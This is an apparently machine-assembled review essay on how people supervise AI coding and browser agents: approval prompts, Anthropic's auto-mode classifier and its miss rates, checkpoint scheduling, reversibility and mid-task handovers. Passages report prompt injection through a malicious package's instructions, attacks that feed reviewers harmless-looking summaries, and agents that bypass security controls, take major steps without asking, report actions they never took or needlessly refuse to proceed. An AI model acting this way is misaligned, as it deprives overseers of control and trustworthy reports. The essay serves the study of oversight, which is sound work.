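If every command had needed approval from both, the testers would have caught just 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal they see repeatedly. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command. Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

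The setting probably explains some of this. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers might catch more on their own machines. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product and did not list the commands.

The article also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Backslash Security cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the classifier blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that a test of an earlier version with deliberately vague requests found much higher rates of both errors.

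Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved real work, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

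Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, with a download program that actually steals data. He doesn't see how auto mode could catch this, and would rather run agents without access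 to anything they could use to cause harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Some of its customers go further, according to accounts it published in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Engineers at one company forbid recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it. An engineer at another company doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

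### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check an agent's code thoroughly may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The share of developers who often did this ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

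Developers who approve actions without close review aren't always being careless, since they may have already isolated the agent from anything valuable. But those who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven action types. These are self-reports and correlations, but they suggest that warning people about incidents won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

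The survey also suggests that approval prompts often focus on the wrong problem. The most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. A prompt about one command gives a developer little chance to notice these larger mistakes.

### How often to check

A check can instead cover several steps at once. An agent that checks with the user only at the end may build many steps on an early mistake, while one that checks after every step takes up much of the user's time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the best schedule in between. They watched eight people supervise agents and found that people commonly checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and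 waited for the agent to redo the rest.

Their model gives the expected time from one verified step to the end of the task. In simplified form, it is

time for the next check + P(no error) × time for the rest + P(error) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo the affected steps + time for the rest)

The full version sums over every possible position of the first error. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that give the lowest total. It can use a different error rate for each step, so it places checkpoints sooner after steps that often fail.

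Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to consider.

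The agent had a high error rate. The researchers assumed that each step was correct 87.5% to 93% of the time, so only about a third of tasks would finish without an error. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and the checks would save less time. The participants also stayed at the screen, though many users prefer to leave an agent running unattended.

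A simpler calculation, separate from Zhou and colleagues' model, shows what determines the interval. Suppose the user checks after every k steps, each check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with probability p, and redoing a step takes r seconds. Checking then costs c ÷ k seconds per step. An error spoils the steps from there to the next check, which is about k ÷ 2 steps on average. The expected redo time per step is therefore p × r × k ÷ 2, and the total is

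cost per step = c/k + prk/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/k² + pr/2 = 0, so the best interval is

k = √(2c/(pr))

If a check takes 10 seconds, 5% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes 20 seconds, the best interval between checks, k, is √20, or about 4.5 steps. Checking and redoing then take an average of about 4.5 seconds per step, compared with 10.5 seconds if the user checks after every step. If only 0.5% of steps go wrong, the best interval grows to about 14 steps. The formula assumes that errors are fairly rare, that every check catches them, and that the agent can redo any step.

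### Why one irreversible step overrides the schedule

That last assumption fails if the third step permanently deletes the only copy of a file. A check after the fourth or fifth step would reveal the mistake but couldn't recover the file, so the check has to come immediately before the deletion, even if it was scheduled for later.

Suppose the file took ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to write. If there is a 5% chance that the deletion is wrong, the expected loss is 1,800 seconds, far more than the 10 seconds a check takes. Even if the user catches only 13.6% of bad deletions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the check saves about 245 seconds on average. But if the agent is wrong only once in a thousand deletions, the expected loss is 36 seconds. Checking is then still worthwhile for a user who reads every prompt carefully, but a user who catches 13.6% of bad deletions saves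 only about 5 seconds per 10-second check, so as agents become more reliable, a prompt is worth having only if people read it.

Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time, and they suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. A check should display the result itself, because the most common error in their pilot was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July.

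### Fewer prompts and standing rules

One remedy for habituation is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the user's attention as limited. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but after three hundred harmless ones is likely to approve a malicious one too. Asking about more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. However, Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often won't help much if people still can't see why a particular request matters.

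Yan's experiment gives another reason for caution. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences.

Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. Its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the rate for the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the comparison doesn't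 show which part caused the difference. People who have written rules may assume that the rules are protecting them.

Yan's figures also imply that people who were asked to approve every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as payments and messages. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the results give some reason to think that people can use approval well when they see few prompts and understand them.

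### Stating the consequences and asking for a reason

A prompt for the folder could read, "Delete 12 files? 9 have an identical copy elsewhere and 3 don't. You can't undo this." This tells the user what will change and which files need attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. This is a correlation, and none of these studies tests whether stating consequences makes people refuse more bad actions.

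As with announcements, the program should supply these facts, not the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks that give reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prompts need to make people think. They draw on the theory that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically and don't easily switch to slow, deliberate reasoning mid-task. Long use of automation also weakens the skills a person needs to spot a mistake. They call for friction at important moments. According to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, users would have to state the reasons or assumptions behind an approval before giving it, but not for trivial actions.

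A user who has to explain why the 12 files are safe to delete might open one of them first. But they might also type "duplicates" every time, since writing a reason can become as automatic as clicking. A question that the user can answer only by checking the files, such as which three have no other copy, would be harder to answer out of habit. Both methods take time, so they make sense only for the few steps that the user can't undo.

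### Autonomy that adjusts

How often an agent should ask also varies from person to person. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that learns this from the user's decisions. Users can set hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, which the program enforces regardless of what it has learnt. For other actions, a statistical model combines 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. In the version they demonstrate, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

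| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action runs and appears only in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action runs, with a note for the user to inspect afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | The agent stops and asks |

Hedwig was tested on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. It was trained on invented decisions by a cautious developer, and a language model judged that this developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, stopped for only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no checks, Hedwig still stopped four times and Claude Code never did. Each system ran only once and no real users took part, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well it would work in practice.

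As with the in-car assistant's updates, a user who has stopped reading accepts everything, so approvals are a poor guide to how much oversight someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. Hedwig also records how carefully users review changes, which might help, and users can withdraw a permission it has learnt. But it doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible, so it would run an irreversible action in the middle band first and tell the user afterwards in a note. Approval history should reduce prompts only for actions the user can undo.

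### Making the step reversible

Making a step reversible is often better than asking for approval. The program can move the 12 files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, copy a database before the agent changes it, or hold an email for a minute before sending it. The agent can then keep working, and the user can correct a mistake later instead of having to catch it in the few seconds they spend on a prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

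A backup can restore a file, but it can't make someone forget an email or make a leaked password secret again. Restoring a database may also erase legitimate changes that other people have made since the backup, so undoing a mistake can do more damage the longer the user waits. The program should keep approval prompts for steps it can't make reversible, and tell the user how long they have to undo other steps, with a message such as "Moved 12 files to the bin. You can restore them until 6 November."

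## Whether users notice mistakes in time

If an agent moves 12 files to the bin, the user may have a month to notice that one of them mattered. If it deletes them outright, the user has only the second or two between the command appearing on the screen and the program running it. Either way, the user has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and stop the agent or reverse the step. The correction is in time only if

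time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time margin

Stopping an agent is usually quicker than noticing or understanding its mistake. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, users of Claude Code can pause or stop it at any time. But a stop button doesn't shorten the time users need to notice and understand a mistake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that call a person in. It measures the time until the person acknowledges the call separately from the time until they are competently in control, and records what the agent does in the meantime. Someone can click "OK" on an alert within two seconds but need another minute to work out which file it is about.

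### How often the user has to look

Suppose a browser agent enters the wrong date in a booking form and presses "Pay" 6 seconds later, while the user is busy with something else and glances at the agent every 30 seconds. If the wrong date is equally likely to appear at any moment between two glances, the chance that a glance falls within the 6 seconds is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. If the user divides these glances evenly among five agents, they look at each one every 150 seconds, and the chance falls to 6 ÷ 150, or 4%.

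Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the user reacts instantly. If it takes 3 seconds to see that the date is wrong and 1 second to click "Stop", a glance helps only in the first 2 of the 6 seconds. In general,

chance of a timely correction = (time margin − time to understand − time to stop) ÷ time between glances

The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

| | One agent | Five agents |
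|---|---|---|
| The user looks during the 6 seconds | 20% | 4% |
| The user looks early enough to stop the payment | 7% | 1.3% |
| The same, if the agent waits 60 seconds before paying | 100% | 37% |

With five agents, making the pause ten times as long makes a timely correction 28 times as likely. The user needs 4 seconds to react however long the pause is, and that uses up most of a short one. A brief pause before a payment may therefore achieve almost nothing, while a one-minute pause can make a large difference.

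To be sure the user looks in time to stop a mistake, the agent has to wait before acting for at least the time between the user's glances plus the time the user needs to react. If the user checks every ten minutes, the agent has to wait more than ten minutes. An approval prompt is better than a delay that long, because it holds the action until the user answers.

The calculation also assumes that anyone who looks will recognise the mistake, but people often miss mistakes even when they are looking for them.

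### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of whether users notice mistakes in time when using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. The hardest was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

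Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents can pay a different price. Two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they "happened to be watching the task at the right time," as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put it. Both asked for the resident price, but the agent failed to supply it.

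Some participants noticed a warning sign but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it. The formula can't account for this, because the user looked in time and understood the problem but didn't think it was worth acting on.

### Three ways to summarise a finished task

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed, and then the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one requirement might be "youth price for the 5-year-old" and one assumption "the family doesn't live in Washington".

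Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was right. They could also say that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct where it was reasonable.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
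| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about 23 judgements. Participants were also thinking aloud, which slowed them down. But even with the specification, they missed about a third of the wrong answers after spending nearly nine minutes per task.

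The specification could show what the agent had not done, an advantage that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two summaries only conveyed confidence in the result.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

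A wrong answer can come from a sensible series of steps. In the aquarium task, an agent should find the adult and youth prices, add up the cost of four visits, and compare the total with the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price appears to take the same steps, and a flowchart of its work could look identical because the mistake is inside the box labelled "Find youth price".

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if most wrong runs look reasonable too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of correct runs and 85% of wrong runs look reasonable. By Bayes' rule, a user who initially gives the answer a 50% chance of being right should raise this only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%, after seeing a reasonable-looking process. Participants seem to have treated such a process as much stronger evidence than that.

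Seeing an agent's process can help users notice a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. Participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. They opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary.

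A trace also shows the user only the evidence the agent collected. One participant pointed out that they could check the agent's path but not the other sources it could have used instead. Every screenshot may support the answer even though a better website that the agent never opened contradicts it.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a diagram. Its program, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph of connected steps that the user can inspect and edit. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained mistakes, and they found more of the mistakes with the graph than without it. But they succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. The graph probably helped by showing people where to look, which doesn't help someone who stops checking once the steps seem sensible.

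### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the trace and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

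| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the researchers' reported averages. By those counts, the new interface didn't help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

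With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the rise in confidence when people missed an error has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and only barely. It is also the most worrying result, because someone who is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to check it again before acting.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't. A product could show a tick only when the program has independently confirmed the claim. For the youth price, it could check that the number appears on a page the agent opened, and show a question mark if it doesn't.

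Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. If an agent guesses a price and then multiplies it correctly, these checks won't catch the guess.

### Review afterwards and correction during the task

The second and third studies measured how well people review an agent's work after it has finished, so they can't show whether anyone would have stopped the agent while it was making the mistake.

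Later review is good enough for the aquarium question because the agent only gives an answer. The time margin lasts until the family buys tickets or passes, which may be days later, so they can easily take 230 seconds to find the error. If the family had asked the agent to buy whichever was cheaper, the same error would have done its damage as soon as the agent paid. A 230-second review would then finish too late if the agent paid any sooner than that after the mistake appeared, even if the user started reviewing immediately.

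Someone who watches the agent live has fewer steps to search, since the mistake is among the last few. But they don't yet have a final answer that might look odd, and an assumption that seems harmless when the agent makes it may matter only later.

Most oversight of coding agents seems to happen after they finish. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers did little monitoring in real time and more often reviewed the finished work. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. These developers saved all the messages their agents exchanged to a text file and read it after the run, but they also wanted to be able to interrupt agents that seemed stuck.

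Epperson and colleagues examined two runs, among others, that ended in a wrong answer. The agents exchanged 71 messages in one and 90 in the other, and the logs came to 6,368 and 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, they would take about 25 and 29 minutes to read.

Reviewing code after an agent has written it is often sensible, because a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. Later review doesn't work for other actions a coding agent can take, such as sending a message or deleting rows from a live database. A developer who is used to reviewing code afterwards may not realise that a particular session needs closer attention.

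Users also need to know whether the agent is still working. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven such agents to identify the decisions their designers face, and their initial list included how an agent indicates that a task has ended. A user who wrongly believes that the agent has finished stops glancing at it, and then has no chance of correcting a mistake in time, however long the agent waits before it pays.

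### Which mistakes people expect to miss

Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. They then had 73 experienced users read short scenarios, each illustrating one kind. Each user rated five kinds on how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice, and said whether they had experienced it.

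The more serious people considered a failure, the harder they tended to expect it would be to notice. The correlation between seriousness and expected ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

| Serious and hard to notice | Less serious |
|---|---|
| Getting around a security control | Wrongly claiming to lack a tool |
| Taking a major step without asking | Asking for permission needlessly |
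| Giving other agents too much power | Stopping before the task is done |
| Reporting actions that it never took | |

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a needless question or an unfinished task appears in the window the user is looking at. But when an agent gets around a security control, the task may go more smoothly than it would have otherwise, and the user sees only that it worked.

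The correlation doesn't show which failures people miss, because Mittal and colleagues collected opinions about scenarios and didn't observe anyone at work. Participants may also have rated some failures as more serious because those failures seemed hard to notice. That would be reasonable, since a hidden mistake can do harm for longer, but it would account for part of the correlation.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who hadn't experienced it but thought it could happen, perhaps because they had learnt the signs. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so someone whose agent had bypassed a security control five times without their knowledge would say they had never experienced it. Of the 17 participants, 5 reported having seen an agent bypass a security control, and 15 reported having seen one give in to the user despite contrary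 evidence. The true gap could be much smaller.

Users' memory of failures is also unreliable. When participants were asked at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that counted as a failure. They recognised many more after reading the scenarios. Of those who rated excessive flattery, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that relies on user reports will therefore not hear about the problems users missed, or about some of the problems they noticed.

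The most common complaint in the Reddit posts, at 15% of the failures described, was that agents kept running without making progress. One user reported that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Someone glancing at such an agent would see a stream of new messages and could mistake them for progress. A display should therefore show what the agent has completed as well as whether it is active.

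A web page can also make an agent's mistakes harder to notice. A shop may pre-tick the travel insurance box, or place a bright "Continue" button next to a pale link for declining an extra charge. Such a page could mislead the agent and a person watching it in the same way, and the person would also have less time to look. A limited search found no study of how well people catch an agent's mistakes on manipulative pages.

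### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best public figures on how people supervise agents in daily use. It covers Claude Code and the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models. Anthropic counts in turns, each of which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

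People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring approval for every action.

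The figures fit this interpretation, but they date from before auto mode became the default. New users may now start out behaving more like experienced users did in February.

Most turns are also too short for monitoring to make much difference. The median was about 45 seconds, so someone who glances every 30 seconds would see such a turn only once or twice, and could just wait and read the result. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes. A mistake in one of those could go unnoticed for much longer, and the user is more likely to be elsewhere.

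People also supervise hard tasks less closely than easy ones. On the service for other companies, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. A model estimated these figures from single tool calls, so they exclude any checks a company carried out elsewhere. By the same kind of estimate, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A user could therefore ignore the agent most of the time without harm, provided they looked at the right moments.

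Anthropic also reports that Claude Code asks questions "more than twice as often", but its article uses the phrase for two different comparisons, which can both be true. The summary says that Claude Code asks for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The body says that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupt in 7.1%. If those figures are right, the ratio is 2.3 and the summary's comparison is correct.

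Neither version is about ordinary tasks, and independent data on those suggest the opposite. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding the user left to it, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two sources cover different users and tasks, so they don't contradict each other outright, but Anthropic's result doesn't show that the agent generally stops itself more often than people stop it.

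In the same sessions, users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it while it was working. Many of these objections are probably ordinary back-and-forth about code, where correcting the agent a minute later does no harm.

### Why interruptions don't show that users caught mistakes

People interrupt agents for many reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of the most common ones:

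| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first two groups clearly involve a problem with the agent's work, though the first also includes people who only added information. If 9% of turns contain an interruption and 32% of those are for context or corrections, users interrupt for these reasons in about 3% of turns.

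Interruption rates don't show what share of mistakes users catch, because nobody knows how many mistakes the agent made. Suppose one user interrupts in 5 of 100 turns and stops all 5 of the agent's mistakes. Another interrupts in 9 of 100 turns but stops only 6 of 30 mistakes. The second user interrupts more often but catches 20% of the mistakes instead of 100%. This could easily happen with experienced users if they give the agent harder work.

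Longer turns could also explain the increase. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stayed the same, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%, even if users paid no more attention than before. Anthropic doesn't report whether experienced users have longer turns, but they may well give the agent larger jobs. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start, since those who disliked the product will have stopped using it.

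Interruption counts don't distinguish between users who stop an agent before it does harm and those who stop it afterwards. A developer who presses "Stop" just after the agent deletes a table is counted the same as one who presses it just before.

A falling intervention rate is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less correction, but staff may also have checked its work less.

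To find out whether people catch mistakes in time, researchers would have to know when each mistake occurred. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a test for approvals in which reviewers receive harmless but incorrect requests, and the program blocks the action before it has any effect. Anthropic's study of dangerous permission prompts worked in much the same way. Researchers could extend this to people who watch an agent or return to it. For example, they could change the date in a booking form six seconds before the agent presses a "Pay" button that they have secretly disabled, and record who stops it. The result would be

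timely catch rate = mistakes stopped within the time margin ÷ mistakes planted

They could then vary the length of the margin, the number of agents each person supervises and how manipulative the page is. Mistakes would have to be rare, or people would watch more closely than usual.

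## Handing control back to the user mid-task

A user who notices a mistake in time still has to do something about it. Often they don't want to end the task, just to correct one thing and let the agent carry on. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of an employee who asks an agent to book tomorrow's shuttle to work. Partway through, the employee interrupts the agent, picks a different seat in its browser and lets it continue. Later, the agent calls the employee back to enter payment details. Each of these is a handover, a transfer of control between agent and user during a task, and it has five stages:

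1. Something triggers it: the user interrupts, the agent asks for help, or a rule requires the user to step in.
2. The agent halts.
3. The user finds out where the task stands.
4. The user acts, for example by choosing a seat.
5. The agent takes over again, with an up-to-date picture of the task.

Magentic-UI is a good test case because its designers built it partly to study how people and agents share a task. Users can click and type in the agent's browser. The program also treats the user as a member of its team of agents. A lead agent called the Orchestrator assigns each step to the user, the agent that operates the browser, or the one that writes code.

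### What starts a handover

Users of Magentic-UI can interrupt at any point and immediately take control of the browser. To decide when to ask the user for help, the Orchestrator relies on a short description of what the user can do. According to this description, the user can clarify the task and solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), but the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents before asking. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording through informal testing, and they note that there is no ground truth for when to interrupt someone.

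An agent that asks for help only after trying every other option can waste a lot of time. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, while its failed runs took a median of 237 seconds. An agent could therefore treat an unusually long run as a sign that it needs help.

The third kind of trigger is a rule. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. A second model judges each button click, which is hard because the same action can open a menu or buy something. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It charged his card about $31 for a dozen. Operator should have handed control back to him just before paying, but nothing triggered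 the handover.

### Actions already under way

Pausing the agent doesn't cancel a request it has already sent. Suppose the employee presses "Pause" just after the agent has clicked "Book". The shuttle company's server may already be creating the booking, although the page still shows the form. If the employee then changes the seat and clicks "Book" again, they may end up with two seats. The program should wait for the website to respond before it hands over the form, or at least warn the employee: "Booking request sent, no confirmation yet. Check before booking again."

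After a user pauses an agent, it can still carry out actions it had already planned. Magentic-UI's browser agent can take several actions for a single instruction, and Mozannar and colleagues often found that it did more than the step's description suggested. A program that checks for a pause only between instructions would let the remaining actions run. To halt cleanly, it has to check before every action and discard any still queued.

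An agent that halts as soon as it is interrupted can leave the user worse off. If it changes a booking by cancelling the old seat and then reserving a new one, a pause between the two steps leaves the employee with no seat. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, after examining 22 agent systems. They leave open whether an interrupted agent should abort at once, finish its current step or undo recent ones. In the booking example, the agent should either finish the exchange or restore the old booking, and the display should show which it is doing.

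### Telling the user where the task stands

When an agent hands back control, the user needs a briefing, especially if they haven't been watching. Magentic-UI marks tasks that need attention with a red dot and collapses the details of finished steps. Most participants in its user study understood the dot, but two found it confusing. Four found it easy to return to a running task, while two found it hard. Two participants wanted a summary of where each task stood.

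For the shuttle, a useful briefing might be: "I've chosen seat 4A on the 08:10 but haven't paid yet. I need your card details." This covers what the agent has done, whether anything is final and what the user has to do.

When an agent hands a task back, its briefing should compare the current state of the task with what the user asked for. A list of the agent's latest clicks would be less helpful. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) gives the reason in a discussion of approvals. Programs check single operations, but harm builds up in the outcome, so a record could contain 47 approvals without showing where they were leading.

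### Changes the agent doesn't notice

When someone takes over Magentic-UI's browser, a message tells them that they are in control and should notify the agent of any changes. They resume the task by sending the agent a message. This makes the user responsible for remembering and reporting everything they did.

The agent can look at the page again, but a screenshot shows only what is visible. Suppose the employee changes the seat from 4A to 9C and also corrects the pick-up stop on an earlier page. The payment page may show the new seat but not the new stop. If the form later reloads, the agent could fill in the old stop from its own notes.

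A screenshot also doesn't show the user's reasons. If the employee chose 9C to sit near a colleague, the agent needs that information in case 9C sells out. An agent that planned to book a window seat might even treat the change as a mistake and reverse it.

The program running the agent could record the form before and after the user's turn, then display, "You changed the seat to 9C and the stop to North Gate. Should I keep both?" Once the user confirmed the changes, the agent would have to ask before reversing them. For a password, the program would record only that the user had filled in the field.

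Participants in the Magentic-UI study often changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed results. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted to return to a finished step, correct it and rerun the task from there. That would work well for a question like the aquarium one, where the agent buys nothing, but rerunning a payment could charge the user twice.

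### Evidence from simulated and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with language models playing the user. The agent ran on GPT-4o and answered 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a more capable model. The other ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

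| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
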